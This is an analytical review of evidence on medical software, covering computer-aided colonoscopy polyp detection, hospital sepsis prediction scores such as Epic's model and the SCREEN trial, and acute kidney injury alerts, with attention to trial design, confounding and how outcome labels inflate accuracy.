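Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with devices, a gain of 4.2 points, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a loss of 0.7 points. If detection at the equipped sites would otherwise have fallen by the same amount, the devices added 4.9 points. In relative terms, detection changed by a factor of 1.083 at the equipped sites and 0.986 at the others, a ratio of about 1.10. Both estimates are calculated from the published rates, without the researchers' adjustments for differences between patients, endoscopists and sites.

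The control sites also show how much endoscopists improved without the devices, improvement that a before-and-after study could wrongly attribute to them. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that 55% of endoscopists who had been finding adenomas in fewer than 40% of patients reached 40% after the devices arrived. At the control sites, 20% of such endoscopists reached it without a device, no doubt partly because a run of poor results tends to be followed by better ones.

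A relative effect of 1.10 is almost the same as the estimate from the eight non-randomised studies, and this 10% gain is about half the gain in the pooled trials. At least here, the people who doubted the trials were right that the effect is smaller in practice, but wrong to conclude that there was none.

### Scales, baselines and use

The gap between the Veterans result and the trials depends on whether detection is measured in odds or risks. Dominitz and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 1.22 (interval 1.15 to 1.28), which GI & Hepatology News described as a "22% higher likelihood" of detecting an adenoma. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% increase in the trials, which comes from a ratio of risks. The odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one. At a detection rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 22% makes them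 1.22 to 1, which is a detection rate of 55%, a relative increase of 10%.

The next table presents the results in a comparable form. The GI Genius row adds up the patients in the 11 trials that Shinozaki and colleagues list, and the Veterans row uses 50.0% as the rate the equipped sites would have had without devices. The ratios are calculated directly from the rates, so they differ slightly from the pooled estimates, which weight the trials differently.

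| | Without software | With software | Gain in points | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 trials | 36.7% | 44.7% | 8.0 | 1.22 | 1.39 |
| GI Genius trials | 47.5% | 53.6% | 6.0 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Veterans roll-out | 50.0% | 54.9% | 4.9 | 1.10 | 1.22 |

The Veterans gain is smaller than the gain in the trials as a whole on every scale. The adjusted odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of 1.10 (interval roughly 1.07 to 1.12), compared with 1.21 in the trials. The z for that difference is about 3.2, which is shrinkage in the terms used earlier. Compared with the published 1.15 for trials of the same product, z is only 1.4. Much of the apparent loss between trial and practice therefore comes from comparing one product with an average of many, in different kinds of patients.

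The same calculation gives a z of about 2.3 for the difference between the roll-out and the four GI Genius practice studies, which had found no benefit. Either those studies were biased, or their clinics differed from the Veterans hospitals in some way that affected the results. For a buyer who doesn't know those clinics well, the roll-out is the better guide, because its sites were chosen at random and there were 139 of them.

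The baseline matters because the detection rate has a ceiling. An endoscopist cannot find adenomas in patients who have none, and finding a second adenoma in the same patient does not raise the rate. To achieve a ratio of 1.21, software would have to raise a rate of 25% to about 30%, but a rate of 50% to over 60%. The veterans were mostly men, who have more adenomas than women, so their baseline was high. Spadaccini and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 trials in which baseline rates and withdrawal times accounted for much of the variation in results. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of software on 1,356 people in hospitals in Taiwan that already had high detection rates. The only significant gain was in an exploratory subgroup with positive stool tests, and it consisted mainly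 of tiny adenomas.

The Veterans data complicate this explanation. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, had expected the devices to help weak endoscopists most, but the gain was similar at every level of earlier performance, even among endoscopists with detection rates above 65%.

Endoscopists may not have used the device in every examination, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect than in a trial. The roll-out measured the effect of having a device in the room, and the records didn't show when it was turned on. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and surveillance examinations. If they used it in 80% of all examinations, and it made no difference when it was off, the gain per examination with the software on would be 4.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 6 points, the same as in the GI Genius trials. The 80% figure is a guess,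 and endoscopists who liked the device may have been more willing to answer the survey, but any figure below 100% would give a gain above 4.9 points.

The agency has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year.

### A comparison of two eras

A much larger study from the same year reported a much greater benefit. Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues used TriNetX, a network of American electronic health records, to compare colonoscopies from 2015–2019 with those from 2022–2025, when the software was coming into use. They matched about 1.5 million patients from each period on age, illnesses and reasons for the examination. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) reports that 0.21% of the earlier patients and 0.11% of the later ones were diagnosed with colorectal cancer 6 to 36 months after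 the examination, a fall of 47%.

The study compared two periods, and its reported design does not separate examinations done with the software from those done without it. Butt called the result a "temporal association, and not causation", pointing out that hospitals were also running quality programmes, endoscopists were paying more attention to their detection rates, and guidelines on follow-up had changed. Follow-up may also have been shorter in the later group. The researchers presented the results in spring 2026, when nobody examined in 2024 or 2025 could have had a full 36 months of follow-up. Unless the analysis corrected for this, the later period would have fewer recorded cancers even if nothing had improved.

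The adenoma figures are another reason for caution. The records showed adenomas in 1.8% of patients in the earlier period and 3.6% in the later one. Detection rates in the studies above range from about 20% to over 60%, so the database missed most of the adenomas that endoscopists found. The doubling could easily mean that clinics had started to code their findings more completely.

The fall in cancer is also implausibly large for an effect of the software. If each percentage-point rise in detection goes with 3% less cancer, the 4.9-point rise in the Veterans roll-out would predict about 14% less. A 47% fall would require a rise of about 21 points, and every endoscopist in the later period would have had to use the software. Matching 1.5 million pairs of patients makes the figure very precise, but it doesn't show that the software caused the fall, because so much else changed between the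 two periods.

### Trials that found little or nothing

Several randomised trials also found almost no benefit from the software, so the disappointing results do not come only from routine practice. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, tested EndoMind, a system they had developed, in five German private practices. Such practices do most of the country's screening colonoscopies, whereas most earlier trials took place in academic centres. The ten endoscopists had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies. The software ran during every examination, but its boxes appeared on the monitor only for patients randomly assigned to the software group.

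Endoscopists found adenomas in 34.5% of 452 patients with the boxes and 32.9% of 462 without them. The 1.6-point difference has an interval of −4.5 to 7.7, so the trial is compatible with both no effect and the 4.9 points in the Veterans roll-out. Lux and colleagues had planned for a gain of nine points over a baseline of 25%, but the true baseline was higher. They also had to drop a sixth practice with 200 patients because documentation errors and equipment changes meant they could not match videos to reports. The trial was large enough to confirm a large effect but had little chance of detecting a moderate one.

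Two other trials in ordinary settings had similar results. In a German trial of a different product, listed in Shinozaki and colleagues, with 1,627 patients at 12 centres, detection was 41% with the software and 39% without. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where the rates were 38.4% and 37.7%. But COLO-DETECT, a British trial of GI Genius in routine practice at 12 centres, found rates of 57% with the software and 49% without it. These varied results suggest that the product, the patients and the endoscopists matter at least as much as whether a study is classed as a trial or as practice.

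One experiment suggests that much of the gain in some trials may come from how endoscopists behave when they know the software is on. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a double-blind study in which the endoscopist could not see the software's boxes, while a second observer watched the examination with them visible. The boxes added only 1.1 points to the detection rate, and most of the extra finds were adenomas under 5 millimetres. That figure may be too low because the endoscopists, like the radiologists in the sequential mammogram studies, may have searched harder knowing that a colleague would see their work.

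### Detection with the software switched off

If the software changes how endoscopists search, it may also affect the examinations they do without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres taking part in a randomised trial. From late 2021, the centres' equipment turned the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the endoscopists were still getting used to the software.

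The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (interval 0.53 to 0.89). All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with an average of 28 years in practice. The number of advanced adenomas (the large or abnormal ones most likely to become cancer) found per examination was almost unchanged, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after.

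This is a before-and-after study without a comparison site, although it took place inside a randomised trial. The trial randomised which days had the software, but not which patients came in October and which in February. The later patients were younger and more often male, and the recorded reasons for their examinations also differed. The adjustment divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so it could not remove every difference between the groups. Zhou also objected that the researchers had not reported withdrawal times or made clear whether all of the later unaided patients had been randomly assigned to their group.

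Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who warned that factors other than the software might explain the drop in adenoma detection. One such factor may be workload. The study includes 795 examinations from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, with and without software. If the centres became that much busier, hurried endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas with any equipment.

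Others accepted the drop but disputed what it meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that endoscopists may shift their attention to tasks the software can't do, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this harmless as long as hospitals maintain unaided skills, for instance by scheduling periods with the software off and auditing examinations with and without it separately. In another letter, two Israeli gastroenterologists pointed to an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the screen when the software was on, as if they were waiting for a box to appear. Such a habit could form within weeks, so it is a more likely explanation than endoscopists losing in three months a skill they had built up over 28 years.

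Budzyń, Romańczyk and a colleague replied that they had meant to raise a hypothesis and that only well-designed trials could test it. They added that in many existing trials, the same endoscopists may have examined patients with and without the software. If using it made them worse at unaided examinations, they would have found fewer polyps in the control groups than endoscopists who had never used it, and the trials would have overstated its benefit. With a drop as large as the Polish one, six points of the trials' eight-point benefit could be an artefact.

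The Veterans roll-out largely avoids this problem because its control sites had no devices. The 4.9-point gain is over endoscopists who had not been using the software, and it already includes any harm to examinations at equipped sites when endoscopists left it off. So even if the Polish result is right, there was still a net gain where the software stayed available. The roll-out can't show how those endoscopists would perform if they lost the devices. A later study of long-term use reported no sign of lost skill, but it was also observational.

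### Cancer and deaths

None of the 44 pooled trials measured whether the software prevents cancer or deaths. Their results on dangerous growths are mixed. Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that endoscopists detected at least one advanced growth in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without (risk ratio 1.16, interval 1.02 to 1.32), but the average number per examination was about the same, at 0.16 and 0.15. The Veterans databases did not record polyp size, but they showed no significant difference in cancers found during the examination and no gain in detecting sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook and can also become cancer.

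The link between detection rates and cancer comes from comparing endoscopists. Those who find more adenomas may also clean the bowel better, look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely. Software that mostly adds tiny adenomas to the count doesn't improve any of these skills, so the estimate of a 3% lower cancer risk for each percentage point of detection may overstate the software's benefit.

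Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated outcomes for Europeans in their sixties who had one screening colonoscopy. Over ten years, 82 in every 10,000 developed colorectal cancer without the software and 71 with it. The interval for the difference ran from 43 fewer cancers to 21 more. The software found adenomas in more people, and doctors ask such patients to come back, so about 640 more people per 10,000 had follow-up colonoscopies, about 57 for each cancer avoided. The model assumed that the software raised detection by about eight percentage points, as in the trials. With the 4.9-point rise in the Veterans roll-out, both the benefit and the burden would probably be smaller.

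An American simulation described in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* projected far larger benefits, with 7,194 fewer cancers and 2,089 fewer deaths nationally. It assumed that the gains in the trials would persist through repeated rounds of screening and prevent cancers, which nobody has shown.

Guideline panels have reached three different conclusions about computer-aided polyp detection from much the same evidence. Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) advised against routine use in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy voted 13 to 6 in favour in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, although it put the modelled benefit at only two fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. Both panels called their recommendations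 weak. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation in *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* because the evidence on cancer and deaths was so uncertain. The panels disagreed mainly about how many extra colonoscopies a small and doubtful reduction in cancer is worth.

A trial to show whether the software prevents cancer would have to be enormous. NordICC, a trial of colonoscopy itself, randomly assigned 84,583 people to an invitation for one examination or to no screening. After 13 years, the invited group had 19% fewer colorectal cancers but no significant reduction in deaths from the disease, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. A trial of the software would compare two groups who had both had a colonoscopy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71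 cancers per 10,000, researchers would need to follow nearly 100,000 people in each group for ten years. During the roll-out, the Veterans sites examined about 35,000 patients with devices available and 75,000 without. By the same calculation, following those patients for a decade would give about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size, and a smaller chance if the benefit shrinks along with the detection gain.

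## Sepsis risk scores in hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a score that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The evidence for it came from the developer's own accuracy test, not a randomised trial, and later studies contradicted that evidence. Whether sepsis alerts save lives is a separate question, and the main randomised trial on it had a favourable but fragile result.

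Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and speed seems to matter. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with 4% higher mortality. But early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many milder illnesses, so doctors recognise some cases late.

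Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released its sepsis model in 2018. The model calculates a weighted sum of many items in a patient's record and converts it into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital set the threshold at 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

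### The accuracy test and the Michigan data

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The score still ranked patients better than chance, so this is shrinkage as defined earlier.

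The software raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalisations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 hospitalisations at Michigan, that works out as follows:

- 66 patients had sepsis.
- The software raised alerts for 181 patients, of whom 22 had sepsis and 159 did not.
- It raised no alert for the other 44 patients with sepsis.

About one alert in eight was correct. The score found only 22 of the 66 cases, and staff would have found 12 by picking 181 patients at random.

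Many of the 22 correct alerts were also of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. In the whole study, Singh's team counted 183 flagged patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about five per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

### Labels that depend on what doctors do

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Singh blamed much of the gap on how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model.

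1. To build and test a score, a developer needs a label for each past patient, which records whether the patient had sepsis and when it began. Epic used the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from the clinician's intervention, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests.
2. Doctors who suspect sepsis often act in stages. They may first order a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen, then a blood culture to look for bacteria, and then antibiotics. If a later stage marks the onset, the earlier ones predict it very well.
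3. The first version of the model included antibiotics among its inputs, so the score could rise because a doctor had already acted.
4. An accuracy test counts that rise as a success if it comes before the recorded onset. On the ward, the alert reaches a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

Labels based on bills also count patients as non-cases if doctors never recognised their sepsis, because the hospital probably never billed for it. An alert could help these patients most. Singh said the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients.

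Defining sepsis by formal criteria, based on test results and vital signs, solves only part of the problem. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:00 and antibiotics at 10:15, the risk score crosses the alert threshold at 10:30, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 11:00. The alert counts as half an hour early, even though the doctor had already ordered the test and treatment.

Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers calculated the sepsis model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

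| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than the hospital's patients overall, since the rate was 5% in both groups.

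The score's dependence on doctors explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis is also harder earlier in a stay, when the record holds less information. To estimate this effect, the researchers built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the Epic model's fall may reflect the harder task.

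The method may also understate accuracy a little, because it represents each hospitalisation by its highest score. Patients with sepsis took a median of five hours to meet the criteria, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances to receive a high score. This could help explain an AUC below 0.5. It does not justify the 0.87, which includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis.

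### Other hospitals

The score also performed poorly outside Michigan. A team that included Singh analysed more than 800,000 encounters at nine other hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The score did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick patients.

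*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from these nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies and found an average AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. Sepsis occurred in 12% of encounters at the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. The two Michigan studies cover overlapping years at the same hospital, which violates the assumption that the results are independent, but dropping one would barely change the average.

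Results for Epic's other models varied. Its score for predicting which ward patients will die or need intensive care had a pooled AUC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its end-of-life score had an AUC of 0.76, against 0.89. A developer's figure is therefore not always too high, and the reasons for a gap need checking for each model.

### The revised model

Epic told TechTarget that the pooled studies had mostly tested its first-generation models (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). All of the sepsis studies had. In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

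*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.

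The new version beat the old one at every site, but the improvement is smaller than a comparison of 0.63 with 0.92 suggests. Wong and colleagues included emergency patients as well as admitted ones. Many emergency patients have minor problems, and any reasonable score will rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Even the old version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of their sites.

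Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, for 198,494 encounters. In 68% of these, the patient went home from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. On the same encounters, it also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance to 0.94 under one based on Medicare's rules.

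The new version's label still depends partly on what doctors do. Both teams used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage, so untreated patients do not count as cases. In Wong's study, staff could see the alerts, and an alert might lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which makes this less worrying. Silent running avoids the problem because staff do not see the alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta's team used only scores from before the first lactate order, but did not fall when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics.

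Even an alert that comes before the official onset of sepsis may come after clinicians would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers showed 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by Sepsis-3. In Wong's study, the typical correct alert came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before that onset, depending on the site, and the lead was less than seven hours at two of the four sites. Clinicians reading about a case for a sepsis survey are probably quicker to suspect sepsis than clinicians on a busy shift, so the seven-hour figure may be too high.

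### Sepsis Watch in a new place

Duke University built Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model, from its own records and has used it since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested whether the model would be as accurate in four emergency departments in Ohio. Across 205,005 past encounters, the AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. At Duke it had been 0.882 on records set aside from the original data and 0.943 on records from a later period.

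The accuracy did carry over to community hospitals in another state, and it lasted through the first two years of the pandemic. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 16% to 24% of alerts would have been correct, similar to the share for the new Epic model.

Testing a model at a new hospital does not show whether its definition of sepsis is sound, because the test uses the same definition. Sepsis Watch's developers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture. If some of the model's accuracy comes from signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, that accuracy will appear in Ohio as well as at Duke. Valan and colleagues added that only a prospective test could measure the model's effect on care.

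### From accuracy to fewer deaths

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the Epic model. But even a crude alert might help if it prompts a nurse to check a patient who would otherwise have waited.

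The best-known evidence that alerts reduce deaths comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that, among patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The study did not randomize which alerts got a quick response, although the 2026 commentary calls it a trial.

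All of these patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not care with TREWS and care without it. The comparison may also be confounded, because a ward with enough nurses will answer alerts quickly and provide other care quickly too. The researchers adjusted for many differences between the patients, but told Freethink's reporter that they had found an association, not a proven cause.

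In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023, before and after the introduction of COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* reports that the model's introduction was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths among patients with sepsis. The study period began during a severe phase of the pandemic, so some of the improvement might have happened without the model.

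Studies that count deaths only among patients with sepsis can also show a falling death rate when an alert has saved nobody, because the alert can lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 patients with sepsis a year, of whom 120 die, or 12%. After the hospital introduces an alert, doctors test more people and record another 150 mild cases that they would previously have treated as simple infections. Three of these patients die, as they would have without the alert. The death rate among patients with sepsis is now 123 out of 1,150, or 10.7%, a relative fall of 11%.

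Counting deaths among all patients avoids this, and adjusting for existing trends deals with part of the before-and-after problem. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients from English hospital groups. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the groups introduced sepsis screening tools. When the researchers adjusted for existing trends in mortality, the reduction was statistically significant in two of the three groups with such tools.

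### The SCREEN trial

The largest randomised test, SCREEN, used a much simpler alert than any of these models (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). The software checked for three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had two of them within 12 hours, it alerted the nurse and the doctor, who had to acknowledge the message.

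The trial covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. According to its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert first ran silently on every ward, then the researchers switched it on in five more wards every two months, in random order. They counted deaths among all patients on the wards, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not distort the result.

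The raw death rates were almost identical. Critical Care Reviews reports 937 deaths among 29,442 patients with the alert (3.2%) and 961 among 30,613 without it (3.1%). The benefit appeared only after adjustment, which gave a risk ratio of 0.85, with an interval of 0.77 to 0.93.

This kind of trial requires a statistical adjustment because most patients without the alert are treated early in the trial and most patients with it are treated late. This trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of patients in the alert group had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. More patients in the alert group also had weakened immune systems. An invented example shows how the two groups can have equal totals even when the alert helps.

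| | Deaths without the alert | Deaths with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 520 of 20,000 (2.6%) | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) |
| Second year | 440 of 10,000 (4.4%) | 740 of 20,000 (3.7%) |
| Total | 960 of 30,000 (3.2%) | 960 of 30,000 (3.2%) |

In each year, mortality is about 15% lower with the alert. Overall mortality is the same with and without the alert only because most patients with the alert were admitted in the year when mortality was higher.

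The correction works if the pandemic changed mortality by about the same proportion on all wards, which it may not have done. Hospitals turned some wards into intensive care units, and the researchers had to leave out data from those periods. With only five wards switching at a time, an uneven wave of Covid-19 could easily shift the estimate.

A 15% reduction in deaths is also large given how little the alert changed care. On the wards where staff could see it, the alert went off for only about 15% of patients. If those patients accounted for two-thirds of all deaths, their mortality must have fallen by more than a fifth to produce that reduction. Nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73% of these patients. Within 12 hours, 14.4% received intravenous fluids, compared with 6.8% of similar patients whose alerts were silent, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%. New antibiotics during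 the stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%. Changing the care of roughly one flagged patient in ten is unlikely to prevent a fifth of deaths among flagged patients, though some of the others may have received the same treatment sooner.

Other outcomes are also hard to reconcile with a big benefit. Patients on wards with the alert had higher adjusted odds of an emergency call for cardiac arrest (odds ratio 1.24, interval 1.02 to 1.50), of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment (1.20, 1.11 to 1.31) and of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often causes infection after antibiotics (1.30, 1.03 to 1.65). They less often needed drugs to support their blood pressure. The extra gut infections could be a harm of greater antibiotic use. The combination of more cardiac arrest calls and fewer deaths is harder to explain, and may mean that the adjustment did not fully correct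 for how sick the later patients were.

SCREEN is still better evidence than the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, because each ward got the alert at a randomly chosen time. Based on SCREEN, the alert more likely than not reduced deaths, but the 15% estimate is probably too high. The trial is also weak evidence about the Epic model, which flags patients by a different rule.

A smaller randomised trial in Thailand tested a machine-learning alert in an emergency department. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. This supports the claim that alerts speed up treatment, though faster treatment does not necessarily reduce deaths.

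*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various designs, mostly weaker than a randomised trial, and found a risk ratio for death of 0.81 (interval 0.71 to 0.91). The ratio in SCREEN, which was randomised, was 0.85, and the two results are statistically compatible (z = 0.6 for the difference). But the pooled studies covered emergency patients, of whom 14% died, while SCREEN covered everyone on a ward, of whom 3% died. If alerts work by speeding up the treatment of sepsis, their effect should be much more diluted in SCREEN, so the similarity of the two ratios is a reason to doubt at least one of them.

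## Kidney-injury alerts and computerised drug ordering

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, use a much simpler rule than the sepsis scores. The rule tracks creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The alert fires if a patient's creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or reaches 1.5 times its lowest value of the past seven days. A rise from 1.5 to 1.8 overnight would trigger it. A doubling of creatinine is classed as stage 2 injury, and a tripling as stage 3.

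The rule needs an earlier value for comparison, and many patients have none on file. *Big Data and Pediatric Acute Kidney Injury* (Sutherland, 2020) describes two substitutes. Using the first test after admission as the baseline misses injuries that began at home, perhaps a third of all cases. If the baseline is instead set by assuming the patient's kidneys used to be normal, long-standing kidney disease gets counted as a new injury, which in adults can overstate the number of cases by half.

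Hospitals had good reasons to want an alert, because about 15% of inpatients develop kidney injury, it causes no symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. No drug reverses it, but a doctor who sees the alert can stop medicines that harm the kidneys, correct the patient's fluids and look for a cause. An alert can therefore save lives only if doctors would otherwise have done these things too late or not at all. England's National Health Service required alerts in all its hospital laboratories in 2015, before any large trial had shown a benefit.

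### Favourable results without randomisation

Most hospitals that studied their own alerts reported good results. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted ten non-randomised studies, seven of which found better patient outcomes.

Al-Jaghbeer, Dealmeida and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical Decision Support for In-Hospital AKI*, compared 181,696 patients from the year before a Pittsburgh hospital group introduced its alert with 346,412 from the two years after. Mortality among patients with kidney injury fell from 10.2% to 9.4%. Among the other patients it fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%, which seemed to rule out a general improvement in care. Adjusted for demographics and other illnesses, the odds ratio for death was 0.76 (interval 0.70 to 0.83).

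Other hospitals reported bigger falls in mortality. Tome, Ramalho and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, found that 30-day mortality at a Brazilian teaching hospital fell from 36.7% to 30.5%. The hospital had introduced the alert together with care instructions, a month of staff training and a pharmacist who checked the patients' prescriptions, so the study can't separate their effects. Patients treated before these changes were also more likely to have weakened immune systems (5.6% against 2.9%).

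*The ICE-AKI study* (Hodgson, Roderick and colleagues, 2018) had a stronger design because it included a comparison hospital. At the English hospital with the alert, deaths among patients who developed kidney injury during their stay fell from 27.5% to 21.7%, an odds ratio of 0.73 (interval 0.56 to 0.95). When the researchers compared this change with the change at the other hospital, they reported an odds ratio of 0.92 (interval 0.86 to 1.00). The two odds ratios are probably not on the same scale, so the second may not mean that most of the benefit vanished. A second hospital adds chance error, which should have widened the interval, but the interval is less than a third as wide on the log scale.

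In Birmingham, Atia, Evison and colleagues (2023), in *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, matched 7,783 patients from the two years before the alert with 7,783 from the two years after. Deaths in hospital fell from 15.5% to 14.2%, a reduction of 100 deaths. There were also 69 fewer deaths at 90 days and 80 fewer at one year. These later reductions were not significant and are less certain, but they are not clearly different from the one in hospital, so the counts don't really suggest that the alert only postponed deaths.

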